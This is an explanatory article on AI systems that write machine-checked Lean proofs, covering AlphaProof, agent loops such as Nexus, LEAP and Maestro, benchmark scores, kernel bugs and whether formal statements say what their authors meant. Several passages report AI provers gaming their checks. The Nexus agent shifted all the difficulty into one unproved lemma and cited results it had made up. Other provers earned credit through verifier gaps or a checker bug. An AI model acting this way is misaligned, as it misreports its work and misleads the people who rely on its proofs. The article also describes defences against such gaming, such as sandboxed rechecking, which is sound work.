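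When the search finds a complete proof, a separate run of the standard Lean program checks it. Another command confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three usual axioms. This second check is needed because the search environment temporarily fills unfinished goals with a private axiom, much like `sorry`.

### Eighty million practice problems

The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then from 300,000 examples of positions and tactics in Mathlib's human-written proofs. Most of its skill came afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems it had to solve itself.

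A prover needs many different theorems to practise on, and people had formalised far too few. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, a task called autoformalisation. They started with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. The model eventually produced about 80 million Lean statements from roughly a million problems, including many translations of the same problem.

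Many of these translations were wrong. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the final translator got 60% right on its first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. These errors hardly matter for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that is either provable or not, so AlphaProof can practise on it.

For each attempt, the training program randomly chose whether AlphaProof should prove the statement or disprove it by proving its negation. Lean checked the result, and the program kept successful proofs and disproofs as new training examples and discarded failed attempts. It prioritized new problems and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time, because AlphaProof learned little from problems it always solved and nothing from those it never solved.

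### Learning while solving

If a long search fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof can train on that problem specifically. Gemini writes variants of it in Lean, such as simpler cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous statements. Promising variants become the starting point for more, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on all of them while it keeps trying to prove the original.

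For the odd-squares theorem, the variants might include these:

- 4 divides n² − 1 for every odd n (a weaker statement)
- k(k + 1) is even for every integer k (a lemma)
- 8 divides n² − m² for all odd n and m (a generalisation)
- 16 divides n² − 1 for every odd n (false, since n = 3 gives 8)

Even the false variant is useful, because AlphaProof can learn from disproving it.

Hubert and colleagues measured the benefit on 258 past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and 189 Putnam problems. Experts had translated all of them by hand. Compute is measured as time on one TPU, Google's AI chip.

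| Method and average compute per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof used 360,000 times as much compute in the last row as in the first and solved just under twice as many problems. With the largest compute budget, it solved about three quarters of the Olympiad problems in number theory and algebra, but only a fifth of those in combinatorics.

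### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof's general training before the organisers released the 2024 problems. Experts then translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. The geometry problem went to AlphaGeometry 2 after a manual translation into that system's own language. The times below come from Hubert and colleagues and from Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

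| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Neither | – |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Neither | – |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, gave full marks to all four solutions. The total was 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Only five human contestants had solved Problem 6.

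Problem 4 concerns a triangle ABC and the centre I of its inscribed circle. AlphaGeometry 2 added a single point E on the line BI so that AEB is a right angle, which created the similar triangles the proof needed. Gowers called finding such a construction "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

Problems 1, 2 and 6 asked for an answer as well as a proof, and a Lean theorem has to state the answer. DeepMind had Gemini generate 500 candidate answers for each problem, and the correct answer was among them every time. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

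The score is comparable to a silver medal, but the conditions differed from those for students, who have nine hours in total and don't have the problems translated into Lean for them. The judges accepted the translation because they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve formally stated problems. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator correctly formalised the three problems that AlphaProof solved.

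### What a perfect checker gives to training

AlphaProof's training avoids the main weakness of DeepSeekMath-V2's training, in which the generator could earn rewards for false proofs if the verifier missed their errors. In AlphaProof, a false proof of the stated theorem never earns a reward as long as Lean's kernel is sound. AlphaProof could therefore train on millions of its own proofs without anyone reading them.

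If a translation accidentally contains contradictory assumptions, the statement becomes easy to prove, but the proof AlphaProof learns from is still valid, so this reward remains correct.

Lean gives less information than a good referee, though. It returns the same result for a proof missing only one small lemma as for an attempt that made no progress. DeepSeek's verifier could give the nearly complete proof half marks. AlphaProof therefore needs problems that it can sometimes solve, so it depends on a huge range of practice statements and, for hard problems, on easier variants.

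Translating the practice problems took about 100,000 TPU days over the whole project, more than the 80,000 used for the main training run. Hubert and colleagues say this kind of training is probably beyond most academic groups.

Translation can also be hard for people. DeepMind's experts failed to formalise Problem 5 of the 2024 Olympiad on the first day. The problem involves a snail called Turbo, who must cross a board while avoiding monsters whose positions he learns only by running into them. A person understands the rules quickly, but a formal version has to define what a strategy is and what Turbo knows at every stage.

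AlphaProof didn't attempt Olympiad geometry because Mathlib lacked basic notions such as the inscribed circle of a triangle, which made many problems impractical to state. Contest mathematics uses a fairly fixed set of concepts, but research often introduces new ones, and someone has to define them formally before a system like AlphaProof can begin. A prose loop can start from the question as a mathematician wrote it.

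### The systems that replaced them

The 2024 announcement also mentioned an experimental Gemini system that worked in ordinary language, with no translation into a formal language. A year later, models from DeepMind and OpenAI that write proofs in prose reached gold-medal level. AlphaGeometry 2 was still useful in 2025, when it solved that year's geometry problem in 20 seconds with Gemini translating the original wording.

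*MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) has since reported kernel-checked Lean proofs of 44 Olympiad geometry problems, including one from 2026. MechGeo uses general-purpose language models to plan each proof and turns selected steps into polynomial equations. To prove that q = 0 when p = 0, it can use algebra software to find a polynomial c with q = cp. For example, if p is x − y and q is x² − y², then c is x + y. The software may make mistakes, but Lean checks the identity, so readers don't have to trust the software, whereas they had to trust AlphaGeometry's engine.

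Lean couldn't guarantee that the problems had been translated correctly. MechGeo proved 29 of its 43 automatic translations of older problems and found counterexamples to the other 14. After experts corrected those 14 statements, MechGeo proved them too.

Outside geometry, general language models that write Lean code and respond to Lean's error messages have largely replaced AlphaProof's specially trained network. Shen and colleagues list three such systems, AxiomProver, Numina-Lean-Agent and LEAP, each reported to have proved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam in Lean. DeepMind's successor to AlphaProof is AlphaProof Nexus.

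## How do language-model agents work with a proof checker?

Most formal systems now use a generator–verifier–reviser loop with Lean as the verifier. A general language model writes Lean code, Lean returns any errors, and the model revises the code until it compiles without a `sorry`.

### The example proof in Lean

Suppose an agent has to prove that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, and it overlooks the same factor of 2 as the faulty prose draft. It replaces n with 2k + 1 and claims that n² − 1 is 8 times k(k + 1). The tactic `ring`, which proves algebraic identities, fails and leaves the equation 4k² + 4k = 8k² + 8k unproved. A capable model can work out from this error that the proof needs the fact that k(k + 1) is even, although the error message doesn't include it.

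The agent might then write a sketch, a Lean file in which `sorry` marks the gaps:

```
import Mathlib

theorem odd_square {n : ℤ} (hn : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := hn
  have h : Even (k * (k + 1)) := by
    sorry
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h
  use m
  linear_combination 4 * hm
```

The line that starts with `have` introduces an intermediate claim, that k(k + 1) is even. The lines after `sorry` derive the theorem from this claim, and Lean can check them before anyone has proved the claim itself. Lean accepts the file with a warning about the `sorry`, where this goal remains:

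```
k : ℤ
⊢ Even (k * (k + 1))
```

Here k is an integer, and the statement after the symbol ⊢ still needs a proof. If the agent cites a Mathlib theorem that doesn't exist, Lean rejects the name immediately. A search of the library turns up the right one, and the agent can complete the proof:

```
theorem odd_square {n : ℤ} (hn : Odd n) : 8 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, rfl⟩ := hn
  have h : Even (k * (k + 1)) := by
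    exact Int.even_mul_succ_self k
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h
  use m
  linear_combination 4 * hm
```

Many systems then run a further program, such as SafeVerify, which confirms that the agent hasn't changed the theorem or added an axiom.

### How much do the errors help?

Error messages help only if the model can use them. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model trained to write Lean proofs, on 30 Olympiad-style problems. With 128 separate attempts per problem, Gemini solved six and Goedel-Prover solved three. With one attempt and up to 20 revisions based on Lean's error messages, Gemini solved eleven and Goedel-Prover solved only two.

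In *Fix, Not Just Resample*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) studied repair one step at a time on 1,990 theorems. One small model proposed steps, and another tried to repair each rejected step using its error message. With five proposals per position, one repair attempt raised the share of theorems proved from 29.9% to 33.5%, but two more raised it only to 34.0%. Almost all the gain came from fixing shallow faults in running a tactic, rather than structural ones such as using the wrong kind of object.

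Repairs also take time. Eight proposals without repair took about as long as five proposals with one repair each, and proved slightly more theorems (34.8%). For these small models, generating another proposal was often as useful as using the error message to repair a failed one.

### The four agents of AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, from May 2026, is a framework for building agents that search for Lean proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) compares four agent designs, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro to write proofs.

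| Agent | How its provers work | Can call AlphaProof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (basic) | Independently | No |
| B | Independently | Yes |
| C | From a shared population of sketches | No |
| D (full) | From a shared population of sketches | Yes |

A prover in the basic agent works in episodes. In each episode, the model makes small edits, and Lean compiles the file after each one. If a `sorry` remains at the end, the model adds a comment about what it learned, and the next episode starts from that file with a new context.

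Agents B and D can send an unfinished goal to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. In one run on Erdős Problem 125, the full agent wrote four lemmas and AlphaProof proved three. The agent then broke the fourth into smaller lemmas, and after several more edits AlphaProof proved the rest.

Agents C and D need a way to choose which unfinished sketch to develop next. Lean can't rank two sketches that both compile and both contain a `sorry`. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks seven sketches at a time by how clear, plausible and novel they are. The system converts these rankings into Elo ratings, like those of chess players, and favours the sketch with the highest value of

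q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1).

Here q is the sketch's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is the number of times provers have started from it, and V is the total number of starts from the 64 best sketches. Suppose V is 100. A sketch rated 0.9 with 49 starts scores 0.94, while one rated 0.5 with three starts scores 1.0. The lower-rated sketch scores higher because provers have rarely started from it.

### What Nexus proved

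DeepMind ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had translated into Lean by early February 2026. It proved nine for a few hundred dollars each, not counting the money spent on the other 344.

The nine statements come from seven numbered problems. Two of the statements are variants of the main question, and one of those variants did not come from Erdős. Two parts of Problem 12 had been open since 1970, although a small change to a construction in the original paper later turned out to answer them too.

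The agent also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Gemini had selected the conjectures as good candidates for automated proof and translated them into Lean. To guard against bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of its sequence.

### How well does the simplest agent do?

DeepMind used the full agent because, when it planned the project, simple loops had done poorly on competition problems. It later ran all four designs on the nine Erdős problems the full agent had solved, and the basic agent solved all nine too. In a cost comparison on six of them, the full agent was two to five times cheaper on Problems 125 and 138, but about twice as expensive on the other four.

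The test favoured the full agent because it excluded problems that only a simpler agent could solve. But a strong base model was essential. The basic agent solved none of the nine problems with smaller Gemini models, and AlphaProof alone also solved none.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, simple loop that gives a single agent efficient tools for editing a proof, searching Mathlib and testing fragments of code. On five of the Nexus problems, with the same Gemini model, h1 succeeded in 82.5% of attempts at an average cost of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for the full Nexus agent. But h1 failed in all 16 attempts at Problem 125, which the full agent can solve.

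The design of a simple loop greatly affects how many problems it solves. AxProverBase, another simple loop, rewrites the whole proof after each round of errors, whereas h1 edits the file in small steps. With the same model and a $20 budget per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems and h1 solved 69.

Mathematicians who use coding agents report a similar change. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (November 2026) that the special workflows they needed in February and March are now largely unnecessary.

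### LEAP and decomposition into lemmas

A model that can't prove a whole theorem may still be able to prove its parts. LEAP, which Kung and colleagues introduced in June 2026, handles each goal as follows:

1. The model writes a prose proof, translates it into Lean and revises it in response to errors.
2. If this fails, the model plans a set of lemmas and writes a sketch that proves the goal from them. It may use `sorry` only in the lemmas.
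3. Lean checks that the lemmas imply the goal.
4. A language-model reviewer judges whether the lemmas make the problem easier.
5. LEAP treats each lemma as a new goal.

LEAP stores the results as a graph. To prove a goal, it needs to prove all the lemmas in just one of the goal's sketches. Sketches can share a lemma, so LEAP has to prove it only once.

Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 Olympiad-style problems that experts translated into Lean by hand. The results below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

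| Method | Basic set (30 problems) | Advanced set (30 problems) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average single attempt | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| At least one success in 128 attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP | 83.3% | 56.7% |

LEAP solved 42 of the 60 problems, or 70%, with two runs per problem. Kung and colleagues describe this as an improvement from under 10%. That baseline is consistent with the average single attempt, which succeeded about 2% of the time, but with 128 attempts Gemini alone solved seven problems, or about 12%.

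Two older systems solved fewer problems on the same benchmark. Hilbert, which splits theorems recursively and combines a general model with a specialised Lean prover, solved 13. Aristotle, which also has specialised proving components and had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, solved 29. Of the twelve problems in the 2025 Putnam, Hilbert solved four, Aristotle nine and LEAP all twelve.

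Step 4 includes a reviewer because lemmas can imply a goal without being any easier to prove. On Problem A5 of that Putnam, LEAP found a proof within two runs, but without the reviewer it failed in all eight. In one failure, the agent expanded a definition, reversed the expansion, and proposed the original statement as a new lemma. This is only one problem, but Tsoukalas and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Nexus. Its agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma, even when prompted not to. It also left some lemmas unproved by citing known results that it had made up.

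### Maestro and reports of failure

A prover can fail to prove a lemma because it needs a better hint, because the lemma is false, or because the whole plan is wrong. Most earlier systems respond by splitting the lemma further or repairing it, without reconsidering the overall plan. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system whose provers report why they failed.

A prover that fails to prove its lemma reports the approaches it tried, the facts it would need, and whether the problem seems to lie in the lemma or in the wider plan. If the lemma seems false, the prover includes a counterexample that it has checked in Lean. A coordinator reads the reports from all the provers and can change any part of the plan.

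The coordinator can also discard proved lemmas. One problem asked for a counterexample to Hilbert's fourteenth problem, a question in algebra. Maestro had built its plan around an unsuitable curve, and the coordinator traced two failing lemmas back to that choice. The coordinator discarded 22 lemmas, 19 of which were already proved. It kept 6 and added 11 for a simpler curve. The proof was complete 1.4 hours later.

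To test whether coordination mattered, Li and colleagues also built a version that only splits lemmas and judges the plans. They compared the two versions on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams.

| Base model | Developer's coding agent | Splitting only | Maestro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77 | 76 | 91 proved, 6 disproved |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70 | 72 | 84 proved, 6 disproved |

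Splitting long proofs hardly helped on its own here, although it had helped LEAP greatly. This may be because strong coding agents already split them without being told to.

Coordination may explain less of Maestro's lead than it appears to from the table. Moalla and colleagues report that h1, with one agent and no coordinator, solved 90 of the FATE-X problems using GPT-5.6 Sol. h1's checker can also accept disproofs, so this result may be equivalent to Maestro's 90. The budgets differed, but the coding agents that Maestro's developers used for comparison may have been a weak baseline.

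### Scores on formal benchmarks

PutnamBench contains 672 problems from past Putnam competitions. In the table, "+ 2" means that Maestro also disproved two other formal statements, which were false because of mistakes in their translation into Lean.

| System | Base model | PutnamBench (672) | Lean-IMO-Bench (60) | IMO 2026 (6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 42 | – |
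| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 667 | 56 | 4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 661 | 56 | 6 |
| h1 | GPT-5.5 | 670 | – | – |
| h1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 6 |
| Maestro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 663 + 2 | 57 + 1 | 5 |
| Maestro | Claude Opus 5 | 669 + 2 | 59 + 1 | 6 |
| Maestro | GPT-5.6 Sol | 669 + 2 | 59 + 1 | 6 |

Maestro solved all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad with three of its four base models. With the fourth, Claude Opus 4.8, it solved five, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved one. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved all six with GPT-5.6 Sol without Maestro. On Lean-IMO-Bench, both coding agents did much better than LEAP had with an older model a few months earlier.

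PutnamBench can no longer separate the best systems. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five that reported 672 out of 672 in August and September 2026. Since nobody can prove a false statement, those totals presumably include disproofs or use corrected statements. One of the five, Aleph Prover, costs about $74 per problem on average, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* page.

Agents still differ on harder benchmarks. On 48 theorems from recent research papers, Maestro proved 34 with Claude Opus 5, while Claude Code proved 19. Neither had web access, so neither could look up the published proofs.

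### Compiler errors and prose critiques

A step that Lean rejects doesn't work as written, although the idea behind it may be sound. A prose verifier's objection, by contrast, may be mistaken.

A Lean error concerns one place in the file. If an agent's proof sketch relies on a false lemma that k is always even, Lean accepts the sketch as long as `sorry` stands in for the lemma's proof. Lean then rejects every attempt to prove the lemma, but the errors don't show that the lemma is false. An agent that only responds to the errors could keep trying to prove it until its budget runs out. A prose critic could reject the plan immediately by pointing to k = 1.

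Lean can confirm this kind of criticism. A proof that a lemma is false shows that any plan relying on it needs to change, and both AlphaProof and Maestro look for such disproofs. Lean has no test, though, for whether a true lemma is as hard as the original theorem or whether an approach is worth pursuing. A language model can offer an opinion on these questions, but it may be wrong. Several formal systems therefore use language models as judges:

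| System | What the language model judges |
| --- | --- |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Which unfinished sketches are most promising |
| LEAP | Whether the proposed lemmas make the goal easier |
| Maestro | Whether a plan divides the difficulty or only moves it |
| Magenta | Whether the finished Lean proof covers the whole prose solution |

In Nexus, LEAP and Maestro, a model's bad judgement can waste computation or discard a good plan, but the final proof still has to pass Lean. In a prose loop, the same mistake can end the run with a false proof. *Magenta* (2026) instead describes a model that gives its verdict after Lean has accepted the proof. If the model fails to notice that the Lean proof doesn't fully cover an argument, the system can still present the proof as support for that argument.

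### Comparing Nexus with Aletheia

Nexus proved 9 of 353 Erdős statements, or 2.5%, and Aletheia correctly answered 13 of 700 Erdős problems, or 1.9%. These rates don't show which system is better at mathematics.

Nexus attempted only problems that volunteers had already translated into Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the selection towards problems that suit Lean. Nexus also counted parts and variants of a problem separately. Aletheia tried every open problem on the Erdős website, using an older base model.

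The two studies also counted different things as success. Aletheia's total includes five solutions that it found in the literature, while Nexus had to produce a complete Lean proof in every case. A fair comparison would give both systems the same problems, base model and budget, and have the same experts judge which results were new.

The systems differ more clearly in the work they leave for people. DeepMind's mathematicians had to search the answers Aletheia approved for errors, and most of those answers were fundamentally flawed. With Nexus, they had to check the statements but not the proofs line by line. The agent first proved versions of Problem 125 and part of Problem 741 that used the wrong notion of density, and it had to start again after the statements were corrected.

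## What does a formally checked proof guarantee, and what can it miss?

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and any others the file or its imports add, provided the kernel is correct. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. According to *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026), the guarantee holds "relative to the imported environment", meaning everything the file loads, including definitions and axioms. The guarantee can cover only the formal statement, even though the Lean website advertises a kernel that "guarantees absolute correctness".

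### The chain of trust

After Lean accepts `odd_square`, a reader still has to trust several things to conclude that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, and each has its own check.

| Link | What could go wrong | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement | It differs from the intended theorem | Read it |
| Definitions | A term such as `Odd` has an unexpected meaning | Read the definitions and test them on known cases |
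| Axioms | The proof relies on an added assumption or a `sorry` | List the axioms it uses |
| Kernel | A bug lets an invalid proof through | Recheck the proof with an independent kernel |
| Surrounding software | Lean displays a proof as checked when it isn't | Rebuild the proof in isolation and export it |

AlphaGeometry's proofs would need a different table, because they depend on its own engine and drawings.

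A large project may contain thousands of definitions and lemmas, but only some of them affect what the main theorem means. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool that finds them. It starts from the terms in the theorem's statement, then follows the terms in their definitions, and so on. It skips anything that appears only inside a proof, because the kernel has already checked the proof. For one theorem about Brownian motion (a model of random movement), the tool reduced the list from 227 items to 14. On a cryptography project with many definitions of its own, the average reduction was only 27%. The tool assumes that Mathlib's definitions are right.

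To list the axioms behind a theorem, a user adds one line to the file:

```
#print axioms odd_square
```

The result should include nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: it is possible to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- `Quot.sound`: when someone groups objects by a relation, related objects end up in the same group.

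This check matters because Lean's editor can show a theorem as proved when a lemma it cites still contains a `sorry`. The list would then include `sorryAx`. If the list includes `Lean.trustCompiler`, Lean ran a calculation in the proof as compiled code and accepted the result unchecked, so the reader must trust Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. This shortcut is common enough to affect scores. When Moalla and colleagues disallowed it, the AxProverBase agent lost 35 accepted proofs across nine runs.

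### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs, each of which let users prove anything, including a contradiction. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding the first, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

A false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, revealed the second bug. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it on July 25. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later, according to their account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition.

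An ordinary proof is very unlikely to trigger either bug. Both required a metaprogram, code that runs inside Lean and builds definitions or proofs, to send the kernel input that Lean's usual checks would have rejected.

An independent kernel is a good defence, but the Collatz case also shows its limits. Chris Bailey's nanoda, a separate kernel for Lean, didn't have the second bug. A week-old copy of nanoda still accepted the false disproof, but only because the disproof also exploited an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied the design of that part. Lean's release notes describe a further bug that affected both the official kernel and nanoda, but probably not lean4lean. Kernels can therefore share faults, as language models that judge the same proof can, but people can find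 each fault in a kernel and fix it permanently.

In the October 2026 interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) asked Leonardo de Moura about trust in Lean. De Moura said users can export a proof and run it through several checkers, two of which are now formally verified themselves.

### Bugs around the kernel

A proof can also look checked when the kernel never approved it. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published a screenshot of Lean appearing to approve a short, nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) attributes the fault to a function that cuts up strings of text, not to the kernel. The firm found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and the developers have since fixed it.

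*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an older bug, fixed in Lean 4.20.0, that let one tactic report success without producing a theorem the kernel had checked. DeepSeek had counted at least three such proofs as successes for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write proofs. Training a model against a buggy checker may teach it to use the bug, as with a flawed prose verifier.

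Lean's manual therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends a program called comparator:

1. A trusted person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code can do little harm.
3. It exports the proof as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, it runs the data through the kernel and confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted file.

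This protected users against the first July bug but not the second. Lean's later release notes confirm that some kernel bugs can get past the export step undetected unless the user also runs an outside checker such as nanoda. Even if every program works perfectly, comparator can't check whether the person in step 1 wrote down the right theorem.

### A theorem with contradictory assumptions

Faithfulness, whether a formal statement has the meaning its author intended, is the main weak link. Two short examples show how it can fail.

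Suppose someone believes, wrongly, that if n leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4, then 16 divides n² − 1. The case n = 3 refutes this, since 3² − 1 = 8. But in translating the claim, a model turns the "or" into two separate assumptions:

```
import Mathlib

theorem sixteen {n : ℤ} (h₁ : n % 4 = 1) (h₂ : n % 4 = 3) :
    16 ∣ n ^ 2 - 1 := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

Here `n % 4` is the remainder. No integer leaves both remainders, so the assumptions contradict each other. The tactic `exfalso` replaces the goal with proving a contradiction, and `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic, finds one. The same two lines would prove any conclusion from these assumptions.

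Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous. The proof is valid, but the theorem applies to no number. Listing the axioms doesn't reveal the problem, because the contradiction is in the theorem's statement. A reader can catch it by looking for one example that satisfies all the assumptions. Trying a few values here soon exposes the mistake, since n = 3 fails `h₁` and n = 5 fails `h₂`.

Contradictory assumptions may be much harder to spot in research mathematics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an example in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, where a faulty definition of a smallest period made the assumptions impossible to satisfy.

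### Subtraction that stops at zero

The second example concerns a claim that is absurd in ordinary arithmetic, that some number stays the same when we subtract 1 from it:

```
theorem unchanged : ∃ n : ℕ, n - 1 = n := by
  exact ⟨0, rfl⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is", and ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean start at 0. The proof uses n = 0, and Lean calculates both sides. Lean accepts the proof because its subtraction on natural numbers can't go below zero, so 0 − 1 = 0. If we replace ℕ with ℤ, the integers, then 0 − 1 = −1 and Lean rejects the proof.

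The same rule can make a true statement false. For every integer k, 2k − 1 is odd, but in ℕ the statement fails at k = 0, where 2k − 1 is 0.

Lean has this rule because each of its functions must return a value for every input of the right type. For the same reason, dividing by zero and taking the real square root of −1 both give 0. Yanahama and Sannai give an example of an AI that tries to write 3/2 = 1.5 but doesn't specify the type of number. Lean treats 3 and 2 as natural numbers, whose division drops the remainder, so the AI may end up proving that 3/2 = 1.

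Lean's documentation describes all these conventions, and programs can look for them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote checkers that flag subtractions and divisions that might behave unexpectedly, contradictory assumptions, and statements that have counterexamples. They ran the checkers on 13 versions of five well-known benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the checkers could also certify a serious fault. Many of the versions overlap, so this total counts some faults more than once. Half of the 398 come from one benchmark that stated problems as axioms, which a prover could "solve" by citing them.

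Faulty formal statements can lower or raise a system's score. In one test, two provers solved none of 20 problems whose formal statements were unprovable. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A statement that is too weak can raise the score, because it is easier to prove than the real problem.

### Errors in statements that people wrote

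Human experts also get formal statements wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the public collection of Lean statements that supplied AlphaProof Nexus with its Erdős problems. The collection contains 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. Contributors wrote the early statements entirely by hand, but most of the recent ones involve AI tools. A human reviewer who knows Lean and the relevant mathematics reads every contribution. The project has still had to fix 291 faulty statements, and the collection may contain others that no one has noticed.

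The project sorts these faults by source. The formaliser may have mistranslated a clear text, or the text may have left a convention unstated or be wrong. In Erdős Problem 480, for example, someone wrote m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. Attempts to formalise Problem 978 revealed that the original question needed several extra conditions, including that a number k be greater than 3 and not a power of two.

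AI provers are good at finding such faults, because a mistranslated statement is often false or suspiciously easy to prove. AlphaProof runs on new submissions and regularly tries to prove or disprove statements across the collection. When the maintainers inspect its results, they mostly find faulty translations. AlphaProof Nexus exposed the wrong notion of density in the formal statements of two Erdős problems. Moalla and colleagues also had to correct the statements of two conjectures in the collection before their agent h1 proved them.

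As a result, a count of solved problems can be misleading. Suppose 4% of 1,000 formal statements of open problems are faulty, and a prover can settle half of the faulty ones but only 2% of the others. It will settle 20 faulty statements and about 19 correct ones. All the proofs are valid, but about half settle the wrong problem. The same arithmetic applies to a prose verifier that reads mostly wrong drafts. The only remedy is to check the statements carefully.

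*OEIS Open* (2026) reports that a human reviewed all 44 integer-sequence conjectures that Nexus resolved and found no mistranslations.

It also helps if the statement was written before the proof. OpenAI's formal proof of its Navier–Stokes result used a statement from Formal Conjectures with only minor technical changes, which left OpenAI little room to adjust the statement to suit its proof, even by accident.

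### How to test faithfulness

If a trusted formal statement already exists, a program can try to prove that a new translation is equivalent to it. For odd squares, a translation might replace `Odd n` with `n % 2 = 1`. The two versions are equivalent because Lean can derive each from the other. If the translation instead concluded that 4 divides n² − 1, it would follow from the trusted statement, but the trusted statement shouldn't follow from this weaker one.

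However, because both theorems are true, a strong prover could prove the stronger one without using the weaker one and wrongly report that they are equivalent. To prevent this, a method called BEq+ uses only a few automatic tactics, which usually can't prove a hard theorem unaided. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) requires each derivation to make real use of the other statement.

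Because of these limits, the test often fails to recognise equivalent statements. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare 183 pairs of translations that had passed their other checks. It confirmed only 113 pairs as equivalent and left the other 70 undecided.

ShadowBench, a test described by Chen and colleagues, breaks a reference theorem into auxiliary statements called shadows. A formal translation of the theorem must imply every shadow, and the shadows together must imply the translation. For the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 if and only if n is odd, one shadow could be the "if" half and the other the "only if" half. A translation that lost one half would fail to imply the corresponding shadow, so its author could see what is missing.

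Neither method works for a new theorem with no trusted formal version. One alternative is to test the definitions. Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 small test theorems, which check, for instance, that a new definition gives the right answer in a known case. These tests can expose a bad definition but can't show that the whole statement is right.

Another is back-translation, in which a model that hasn't seen the original puts the Lean statement back into prose, and someone compares the two texts. Yang and colleagues used this to build Lean versions of the theorems in TCSAlgBench. Two language models had to agree that each statement matched its back-translation and wasn't trivial. Only 221 of 398 theorems got a statement that compiled and passed these checks.

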